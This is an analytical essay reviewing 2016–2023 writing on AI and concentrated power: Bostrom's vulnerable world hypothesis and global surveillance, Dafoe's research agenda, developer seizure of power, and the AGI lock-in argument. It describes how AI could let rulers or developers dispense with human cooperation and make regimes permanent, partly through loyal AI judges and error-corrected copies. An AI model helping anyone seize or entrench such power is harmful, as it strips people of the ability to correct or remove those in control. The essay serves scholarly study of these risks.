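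The report considers only technology that existed in 2018 or seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out indirect threats such as mass unemployment. It also leaves out threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race that erodes safety, though it calls these "real, important, and urgent". AI that surpasses people at everything is outside its main scope too. A developer who used AI to seize a country would fit the report's definition of malicious use, but few people in 2018 expected AI capable of that by 2023. The time limit therefore excluded claims about existential risk, and the report doesn't show how likely its authors thought such a seizure was in the longer run.

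Their proposed remedies still affect who holds power. They wanted researchers to consider assessing risks before publication and using licensing schemes that route access to a system through a central provider. Both measures make sense against fraudsters and terrorists, but licensing also lets the provider decide who can use the technology. Forethought, by contrast, later advised spreading access widely.

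### Rulers who need fewer helpers

Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked recordings. Brundage and colleagues thought these dangers were greatest in authoritarian states, but feared that democracies might also lose the ability to hold truthful public debates. Facial recognition, for example, is useful to a police state because once a system exists, applying it to another camera costs much less than hiring another analyst. Suppose a secret police force has 5,000 analysts who can each follow 20 people. It can watch 100,000 people and has to guess whom to choose. With software, it could watch everyone and would no longer depend on analysts who might warn a friend.

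By the 2018 revision of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), if not earlier, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had written that automated security and surveillance could help a regime sustain itself "without support from wider elites or the public", and that its members could then keep more of the country's output and control citizens more closely. This goes further than saying that better surveillance makes a ruler more effective. It contains both C1, the premise that rulers have needed many people to cooperate, and C2, the premise that AI can remove this need. But the passage is only two sentences long, in a list of ways that AI might redistribute wealth and power.

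Dafoe discussed the subject at greater length in the research agenda he drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018. He named four sources of catastrophic risk, an early form of his later risk clusters, and listed "robust totalitarianism" first. Lie detectors, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders, leaving even democracies open to capture. The agenda already contains his point that autonomous weapons could mean a dictator no longer needs the consent of officers and soldiers.

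Dafoe's language became stronger during 2018. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford in January, lists "reinforced authoritarianism" among the extreme challenges from AI. The August agenda changed this to "reinforced totalitarianism" and added a race that sacrifices safety. The change of one word is only slight evidence that his views had changed.

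The agenda also describes ways AI could help citizens. Personal advisers could help people take part in politics more easily. Software could search social media for people who share a neglected view and help them organise, or let an American voter promise to back a third party if 40% of other voters did the same. Encryption might let the police search data for evidence of crime without reading everyone's messages.

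Dafoe suspected that a really useful AI personal adviser would need something close to general intelligence, and so would arrive late. If that were right, governments would have better tools for repression well before citizens had better tools for resisting it. This would weaken Greenblatt's later objection that people with good AI assistants wouldn't let their power slip away. So far the order looks less unfavourable than Dafoe feared, since millions of people already ask general-purpose chatbots for advice and no army has replaced its soldiers with machines.

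### Twelve aims for people who disagree

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wanted to give advice that would be useful to people with different politics, and called their method a "vector field" approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point, like a map of wind directions. Here the points are political views, and the arrows show how each view should change if superintelligent AI is on its way. If someone gives economic equality a weight of *X* today, *f*(*X*) is the weight they should give it in the new circumstances. A socialist and a libertarian start with very different values of *X*, but both may have reason to give equality more weight.

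Twelve desiderata, or desirable features of policy, came out of this.

| Group | Desideratum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | People develop safe superintelligence and enjoy its benefits reasonably soon. |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Developers can make AI behave as intended, and they take care to do so. |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | If only drastic measures can prevent a global catastrophe, somebody takes them in time. |
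| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems stay orderly during the change. |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains. |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Worthy causes that cost almost nothing in a very rich world get what they need. |
| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power don't concentrate or change hands more than necessary. |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Nobody mistreats digital minds that can feel. |
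| Population | Population policy | Societies coordinate decisions about creating new minds. |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | The people or bodies in charge can think afresh and understand the technology. |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Authorities can act quickly worldwide, or slow AI down enough to deliberate. |
| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit the circumstances. |

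The argument for universal benefit is that anyone put at risk when others build a superintelligence should, in fairness, share the rewards. That includes a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity, depends on how large those rewards might be. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. In a world that rich, it might hardly matter whether those in power gave away 1% or 10%, as long as they gave something.

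Continuity is the desideratum most directly opposed to the concentration of power. The argument for it is that most people have a reason to agree to keep power fairly widely spread while nobody knows who will build superintelligence. They would rather be certain of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none, although the expected number of lives is one in both cases. This won't persuade someone who craves power over others, or a developer who already expects to win.

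Continuity also protects whoever is rich and powerful now. The paper concedes that, disruption aside, people who start out poor would gain on average if everyone swapped places at random. It replies that those who favour the poor usually want to reduce inequality rather than have a few poor people swap places with the rich by luck. That reply is fair, but a poor person could reasonably ask for more than continuity.

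Sharing wealth is also different from sharing power. According to a footnote in the paper, an epsilon-magnanimous future could come about because many actors each have some influence, or because a single "extremely empowered actor" is at least slightly generous. A dictator who kept everyone well fed and entertained would satisfy both universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity.

The same limit applies to the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors including Dafoe, Flynn and Garfinkel published in 2020. AI companies would commit in advance to giving away a substantial part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company that gave away half of such profits could prevent a great deal of poverty, but it would still own its AI systems and decide what they did.

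Population policy is relevant to gradual disempowerment because digital minds with the vote could copy themselves to win elections. A single digital citizen who doubled in number every day would outnumber a town of 10,000 human voters after two weeks. Bostrom and colleagues saw three options. A democracy could deny equal votes to minds just like human ones, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political influence go to whoever can pay for the most copies. They also mentioned making votes hereditary, so that anyone who creates a new mind has to split their vote with it. People would then keep their share of power however fast others multiplied, but any group that started with an unfair share would keep it too.

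### A developer with a long lead

The vector field paper treats a seizure of power by developers as a limiting case, in which the first superintelligent AI, or whoever controls it, might gain a decisive advantage and determine the whole future. The paper leaves open how a company's staff, rivals or government would respond while this was happening.

Dafoe's agenda discusses powerful companies mainly in terms of oligopoly, a market that a few firms dominate. A company with better AI attracts more customers, whose data help it improve its AI further. An AI service is also expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer, which favours firms that are already large. A few companies might therefore capture most of the value. The section on oligopoly lists 11 questions, on topics including patents, China's advantages, government support for national companies and whether firms would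 move abroad to avoid tax. None is about whether the owners of a dominant company could use it to rule. Dafoe came closer to that question in his introduction, where he asked how much it matters whether the leader of an AI race is governed transparently, or by scientists.

He also gave an argument for exclusive access to advanced AI. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. A long lead would give a developer time to be careful, but also the exclusive access that Forethought later feared.

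OpenAI addressed developers' power explicitly in its charter of April 2018. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The charter doesn't define "unduly" or give outsiders a way to enforce the promise. OpenAI also pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project with similar values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This would make a race less dangerous but leave one fewer independent developer to check the winner.

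| Document | Misuse by outsiders | Abuse by governments | Seizure by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues | A "doomsday device" that is cheap to build | Regimes that no longer need wide support | A first mover that determines the future |
| Brundage and colleagues | The main subject | Surveillance, propaganda and deception | Largely excluded by the five-year limit |
| Dafoe | A mention of terrorists who hack self-driving cars | The fullest treatment | Indirectly, through oligopoly and racing |
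| OpenAI's charter | A general promise not to enable harm | The same general promise | A promise about its own influence |
| The Windfall Clause | Not covered | Not covered | Shares profits but not control |

### Consent, speed and world government

Bostrom and colleagues noted that AI could undermine the usual tests of legitimate power. One such test is consent, which makes many things acceptable that would otherwise be wrong. A "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, could get a population to hand over its rights in a way that counts as free consent by today's standards. They suggested that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser of their own, much as the law gives extra protection to children.

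The paper is more sceptical about political participation. People value participation because voters know things that officials don't, because it makes officials consider different interests, and because it is good in itself. A superintelligent AI might learn everyone's preferences without a vote, which would remove the first two reasons, and people might come to see wanting to take part as "quaint and perverse". The paper presents this as an example of a norm that needs re-examination, not as a recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues would object that voting also lets people remove a government that has stopped listening, and an AI that knows what they want doesn't give them that power.

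The process desiderata require wisdom, adaptability and speed, including the ability to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements much faster than states negotiate treaties, but they don't require legitimacy or accountability. Conditional stabilization might call for a singleton or intensive worldwide surveillance. These powers could save lives in a real emergency, but they would also be useful to anyone planning a coup, who would probably claim that there was an emergency. The paper's desiderata therefore conflict on whether to concentrate power, and the paper doesn't say which should prevail.

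In his agenda, Dafoe reduced the desiderata to two principles, security and autonomy, and acknowledged that they were in tension. Keeping AI safe might require central control over its development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. He thought cooperating countries might manage this without a central power but might also need one, and he asked which arrangements would infringe least on people's freedom.

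He described four kinds of international body, each stronger than the last. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violations, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would develop advanced AI under its own monopoly, on the model of the Atomic Development Authority that some American officials wanted for nuclear technology after the Second World War. He then asked what people know about building a government that won't slide "into totalitarianism and other malignant forms".

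Dafoe listed the safeguards of existing democracies against such a slide: free elections, protected rights, independent courts, divided powers and federalism. He advised the field to learn from political scientists rather than reinvent good government. That is sensible, but these safeguards depend on human cooperation. A court order for a president to leave office may have no effect if machines controlled by the president have replaced the police. Dafoe warned that advanced AI could make earlier insights less relevant, but he didn't apply the warning to these safeguards.

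### Nine pages on safety, three on forms of government

The main text of the agenda runs from page 5 to page 51. The table shows how much of it covers each subject. A page counts in full if any part of the relevant section appears on it.

| Subject | Pages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 25–33 | 9 |
| Racing, and how to avoid or end it | 43–47 | 5 |
| Forms of government, including surveillance and repression | 35–37 | 3 |
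| International economics, including oligopoly | 39–41 | 3 |
| Institutions, including safeguards against capture | 50–51 | 2 |

Safety and racing take up 14 pages, and the three subjects connected with power take up 8. The second figure overstates the coverage of power, since most of the economic section is about rivalry between countries, and only the last of the pages on institutions discusses capture. Without the pages on rivalry and the other pages on institutions, about four remain. The question about malignant government, however, is counted under racing because it falls on page 47.

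The difference is more lopsided when measured by the number of questions: the section on race dynamics contains 18, while the one on forms of government contains one, about how far AI will make surveillance cheap and effective. This count exaggerates the difference because Dafoe wrote about government mostly in statements. Length doesn't show how much he cared about a subject either. He warned readers not to expect strong advice about priorities, and the safety pages are long partly because he had dozens of technical papers to cite.

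His discussion of repression and persuasion, by contrast, is a single paragraph without a footnote. He makes the point about soldiers' consent there, and ends by asking researchers to map these trends, study their consequences and propose safeguards.

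## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for global surveillance

Dafoe had listed cheap surveillance among the ways AI could lead to totalitarianism. A few months after Dafoe's agenda appeared, Bostrom circulated a paper arguing that civilisation might one day need surveillance to survive. The paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck, not wise policy, and they can't put a ball back.

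### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed it. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, after a few cities had been destroyed, the police might have confiscated all glass and executed people on the spot for keeping batteries.

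His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Preventive policing is weak. States can't reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
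- Global governance is weak. Countries have no dependable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

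### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Bostrom's label | Who causes the disaster | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A few people who want destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, with a strong reason to attack | A safe nuclear first strike | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Very many people who each do slight harm | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
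| Type 0 | People who mean no harm and misjudge a risk | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

The amount of policing needed to prevent devastation depends on how many people each attacker could kill. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If all 8,000 tried and each could kill a million people, the police would have to stop about 85% of them to keep the deaths below his threshold. If any one of them could release a pathogen that kills billions, the police would have to stop them all. To have even a 50% chance of doing so, they would have to keep each attacker's chance of getting through to about 1 in 11,500 or less. The case for watching everyone all the time is therefore much stronger for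 the pathogen than for a weapon that kills a million people.

The first-strike scenario does not depend on such people. It resembles the case of trackable submarines that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used that same year to illustrate structural risk. Bostrom imagines that missile launches had also been hard to detect during the Cold War, so that whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well. Leaders with ordinary motives would then have faced strong pressure to attack. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligence could create this kind of vulnerability if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

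In the climate example, Bostrom imagines an Earth several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, heading for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. Each driver and factory would contribute a little, for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience, and nobody could cause the devastation alone. He guesses that half the world might take an action that saved them less than 1% of their annual income, even if the combined effect ruined civilisation.

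This is a slow catastrophe without a takeover, and it resembles gradual disempowerment, in which each company saves money by replacing its own workers. But Bostrom measures devastation by deaths and lost output, so his definition wouldn't cover people losing all their influence while the economy boomed, unless they also lost reliable access to food and shelter on a huge scale.

Bostrom illustrates unforeseen disaster with two nuclear tests. Before the first explosion in 1945, physicists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, physicists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that we may consider it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

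### A camera around every neck

As the hypothesis is defined, civilization could avoid devastation in four ways: by stopping technological development, changing human motives, strengthening policing, or strengthening global governance. Bostrom dismisses a complete halt as unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this may only postpone the danger.

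He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger from easy destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing attacker or thousands. If the number needed is between 1 and 10,000, and each tenfold step is equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers covers log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of a step out of four. This reduces the risk by about 7.5 percentage points.

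The remaining options are policing and governance. To show what extreme policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. The Orwellian names are deliberate. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output, and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

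Monitoring citizens wouldn't stop states from attacking one another. It might make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Bostrom therefore wants a global authority that could, for example, order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect every country. It might also have to force countries to monitor their citizens. If one pathogen release could kill billions, he would compare a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

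The authority wouldn't have to be democratic to serve this purpose. Under the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, possibly by means that weren't fully legitimate. This is much closer to rule by a small group than the word "governance" suggests.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority track down people with unpopular opinions. If an ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow an experiment that could show a better way. But just before he discusses policing and global governance in detail, he says he will write almost nothing about their downsides, partly because these are already well known. He also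 leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the downsides.

A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass murder. Nobody could build a worldwide monitoring system in a few days, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if its builders never intended to use it that way.

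As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing each party only the information it needs. In a footnote, he imagines showing anonymised recordings to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities only if at least ten of them want an investigation. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but existing governments give limited grounds for confidence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong courts and oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

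In another footnote, Bostrom applies the hypothesis to rulers. Today a leader who killed much of his own population would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Bostrom points out that these restraints would weaken if a centralised AI police force could suppress any revolt and robots could replace the workers. Here he clearly states C1 and C2, the premises that rulers have needed many people and that AI can remove the need. He then offers the reassurance that a ruler with such a police force wouldn't need to kill anyone to stay in power, and that an automated economy could give all citizens a high standard of living for a small share of its output. This reassurance covers only mass killing, because the citizens would still have no way to remove the ruler.

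Bostrom's low threshold for devastation, the death of 15% of the world's population, creates a further problem. He chose it because even people who distrust surveillance might accept more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. But under his 2002 classification, humanity could recover from such a loss, while a permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. He estimated in 2013 that the Earth's future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives, and 15% of the present population is 1.2 billion. If permanent tyranny made all of those future lives worthless, preventing an otherwise certain devastation of the minimum size would justify adding only about one chance in eight million of such a tyranny. But life under a tyranny might still be worth living, and a devastated world might never recover. If the black ball would kill everyone, the same arithmetic can favour surveillance.

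### When is it safer to spread power?

Bostrom sees the danger mainly in power that is too widely dispersed, whereas Forethought fears power in too few hands. Each can be right about a different technology. Suppose 100 groups have a technology and each has a 1% chance of misusing it. If any one of them could do irreparable harm alone, as with a recipe for a pathogen, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, and limiting access to a single group would reduce it to 1%. But if the other 99 groups could stop anyone who tried to seize power, as is probably true of robot armies, limiting access would remove that protection.

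Advanced AI could belong in both, since the same system might design a pathogen and command the robots. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on factors such as accountability and whether people can contest decisions.

Bostrom argues only for the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. That limit is hard to build into surveillance equipment, though, because a camera that can show someone assembling a bomb can also show them printing a political leaflet.

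### Is there a black ball, and would surveillance stop it?

Robin Hanson replied to the draft on his blog in November 2018. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for unfamiliar dangers. He also doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, and had not yet seen a data series showing it. He later added a comment by Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. By one index of lethality per dollar, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. The missing trend is a good reason not to build a panopticon now. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which concerns inventions that nobody has made yet.

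*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay submitted to a contest for criticism of effective altruism, objects that surveillance would do harm even if black balls exist. Its author argued in the comments that good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered pathogen, and that a state that monitored everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, just as nearly every country pays for wasteful farm subsidies because they benefit a small and politically active group. A commenter answered that a black ball devastates civilisation by default, so Bostrom's example already assumes that masks won't be enough.

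The answer is correct but makes the hypothesis less informative. If every technology with an affordable defence is excluded, only drastic measures remain by definition, and the argument depends on how likely a technology without such a defence is. The answer also doesn't refute the point about subsidies. Having the power to prevent a disaster doesn't give a government a reason to use that power well.

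In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković questioned whether the number of dangerous people would stay the same. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism radicalises people in a similar way, so surveillance that creeps towards it could produce more of the attackers it is supposed to catch. He would rather reduce totalitarianism and map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers know which ones to avoid.

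A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. Bostrom's reasoning about the apocalyptic residual also counts against the objection. If halving the number of attackers changes the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it shouldn't change the risk much more. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary if we are unlucky.

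### A world that breaks without a villain

Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argued that civilisation could collapse from white and grey balls alone, because each useful technology makes people depend on more systems. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if one of these failed. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of them affects many farms at once.

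If a system needs all its parts and part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). If each part has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, a system with 100 parts has about a 9.5% chance of failing that year, and one with 1,000 parts has about a 63% chance. Real systems can have backups, but these may share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers who thought they had several suppliers of metallic paint discovered that those suppliers all bought pigment from the same factory.

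Manheim expects companies to spend too little on resilience because a company can lose no more than its own business, while its failure may bring down others. He concedes that the trend could reverse if engineers found cheap ways to make systems robust, as they have for computer networks. His hypothesis also requires failures to spread and old methods to become unavailable, so it is far from certain.

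Preventive policing wouldn't stop this kind of collapse, because nobody is trying to cause it. Global governance might help, and so might investment in technologies that keep working when others fail. Manheim's point about shared weaknesses also counts against a single worldwide monitoring system. A bug in its software, or a tyrant in charge of it, would affect every country at once, with no independent system to fall back on.

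### Did the paper make concentrated power look safer?

Other scholars worried about the effect of such proposals on policy. Nathan Sears warned in *Existential security* (2020) that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complained that influential work on existential risk recommended dangerous remedies and was open to misuse. In the 2024 book version, they used the term "response risk" for the possibility that a remedy does more harm than good. Hobson and Corry (2023) asked in the subtitle of their article on existential security whether it meant safeguarding humanity or globalising power. Ćirković thought they had misunderstood Bostrom, who would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

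Readers disagree about what Bostrom recommends. Two commenters on the essay on Enlightenment values insisted that he mostly analyses surveillance rather than recommending it, though one thought he should have been clearer because so many people had come away with the opposite impression. The essayist pointed to the summary of policy implications at the top of the paper, which calls for worldwide real-time surveillance if civilisation is to have a general defence against easy mass destruction. According to Futurism, Bostrom told a TED conference audience that mass surveillance and global governance carry "massive risks".

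The paper leans towards concentrated power, whatever Bostrom intended. He develops the benefits in detail, gives the dangers a few paragraphs, and puts the passage about AI police and robot workers in a footnote. This doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind. Reading the works that cite the paper and counting how many treat surveillance as a remedy, a threat or both would give better evidence. Even then, people who already favoured central control might be more likely to cite it, so one would also want to know what the same writers thought before 2019.

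A few later texts suggest that the fear of concentrated power persisted. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* classifies a stable surveillance regime as an existential catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments trying to prevent misuse might resort to intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted minority, and that the resulting concentration of power could be irreversible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and global government, both parts of Bostrom's remedy, among the developments that could let those in power make their views permanent.

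## Lock-in, or how AI could make institutions permanent

A worldwide surveillance state would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never dismantle it. Most past tyrannies fell or softened within a lifetime, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain what AI would change. Writers on existential risk use the term "lock-in" for values or institutions becoming so stable that later generations cannot change them.

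### Stable is not the same as locked in

The American constitution is very stable, but people can still change it, sometimes in unusual ways. In 1982 a Texas student, Gregory Watson, found an amendment on congressional pay that James Madison had proposed in 1789, and argued in a term paper that the states could still ratify it. He got a C and started writing to senators, and the amendment became law in 1992. The story comes from the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill's book on why the distant future matters morally.

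Institutions and values can also be locked in separately. Suppose machines enforce a rule that every government must hold elections and leave office if it loses. Elections are then permanent, but voters can still change their minds about war, religion or taxes. Alternatively, empires, republics and companies might succeed one another for a million years while every ruler holds and enforces the same creed. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* covers this second case, and defines it as a state in which nobody can alter the values that determine the long-term future.

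A reader called Sashas, commenting on Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), found locked-in values implausible but was familiar with stable bad institutions from having lived in Wisconsin. Elections for the state legislature there had largely stopped reflecting what voters wanted. The state's supreme court struck down the district maps that December, so even this system wasn't locked in.

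### A world with no neighbours

Bostrom's singleton, the kind of world authority he thought could control evolution, was an early form of the idea. Bostrom (1998) used the word on a mailing list, where he explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds. In *What is a Singleton?*, which a philosophy journal printed in 2006, Bostrom (2005) wrote that a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its territory, such as taxation.

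He also described the checks on bad government that a singleton would remove. If one country ruins its economy, others may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to happier places. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because no country lies outside it. Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. He didn't explain what would keep its own aims from changing. A government that nobody can overthrow can still reform itself, as the Soviet leadership tried to do under Gorbachev.

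In *The precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made permanence part of the idea of existential catastrophe. He wrote that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These futures include extinction, a collapse without recovery, and dystopias that nobody can escape. He classified the dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

Dystopias can be enforced, undesired or desired. In an enforced dystopia, some people impose a system they want on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system. The EA Forum's entry on dystopias gives an example from Scott Alexander, a society whose two rules are that everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none of them can safely be the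 first to stop. In a desired dystopia, most people are content even though their world lacks nearly everything of value. The entry's example is Bostrom's economy of mindless outsourcers, whose inhabitants might insist that they were conscious.

A coup would normally lead to an enforced dystopia, whereas competition could produce an undesired one. But an enforced dystopia can become a desired one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill pointed out that a dictator who could design the next generation, human or artificial, might make it love the regime. He would then no longer need to watch anyone.

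### What AGI would make feasible

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman gave the fullest argument that lock-in is technically possible. The title page is dated October 2022, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is the web edition. Lukas Finnveden, the lead author, later co-wrote the Forethought paper on coups.

Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. But an AI built to dislike a certain change may have the power to make it and still never do so, which leaves it unclear whether the change is "possible". Finnveden and colleagues therefore define lock-in by predictability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run form before then and much less afterwards. Human extinction counts as a lock-in by this definition. So does a society that has reflected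 for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback, because such a case is very different from locking in a rash decision.

Their three claims all assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

| Claim | Their confidence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| People can preserve detailed goals without losing information. | They call the argument solid. | Digital storage in many places, with regular repair |
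| AI systems can pursue those goals faithfully for as long as the institution lasts. | Somewhat less certain, though more likely than not | AI of about human level that shares the goals, and heavy spending on tests |
| A dominant institution can survive disasters and rivals. | They call this solid too. | Most of the world's economic and military power at the start, and no powerful aliens |

They are especially confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, but claim only that the arguments fairly robustly justify a probability of at least 20%. They are not predicting here that people will build such a society.

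### Three copies and a vote

Writing preserves people's words but not the judgement behind them. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues describe preserving a whole mind instead. This could be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders.

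A computer stores such a mind as a long string of 0s and 1s, and faulty hardware can flip one. Suppose an institution keeps three copies, and each copy of a given digit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. Once a year, the institution compares the copies and restores whatever the majority shows. This goes wrong only if at least two copies have flipped, which has a probability of

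3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Five copies reduce the risk to about 0.00001, and each further pair divides it by between 25 and 30. Without the yearly repair, errors would build up until the copies were useless. Even with repair, the chance that the digit goes wrong at some point in 1,000 years is about 26% with three copies. With nine copies, it is only about 1.2% in a million years. Ordinary hardware is far more reliable than this example assumes, and engineers have more efficient methods than plain copying.

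The calculation fails if the errors aren't independent. If a single event, such as a fault in the repair software, also has a 0.1% chance each year of corrupting every copy, the risk with three copies rises to about 0.13% a year, and extra copies can't bring it below 0.1%. Over 1,000 years, such an event has a 63% chance of happening. Finnveden and colleagues suggest spreading copies across the Earth, and later across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy them all. This would protect the data against earthquakes and other local disasters, but not against a fault that every copy shares.

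### Keeping the judges loyal

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but an AI that is running correctly can still learn something that changes its values. An institution that governs a changing world has to learn, and its AI systems' values may be mixed up with their habits and beliefs, as human values are, so learning could change those values too.

The main remedy is for the institution to load an unchanged copy of the founding AI when a hard case comes up, tell it the facts and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Because the way someone summarises the facts could influence the ruling, several copies hear the evidence in different orders and then discuss it. Other copies supervise the systems that do the daily work. A majority vote can remove random drift, but it doesn't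 protect against an argument that would persuade every copy that heard it.

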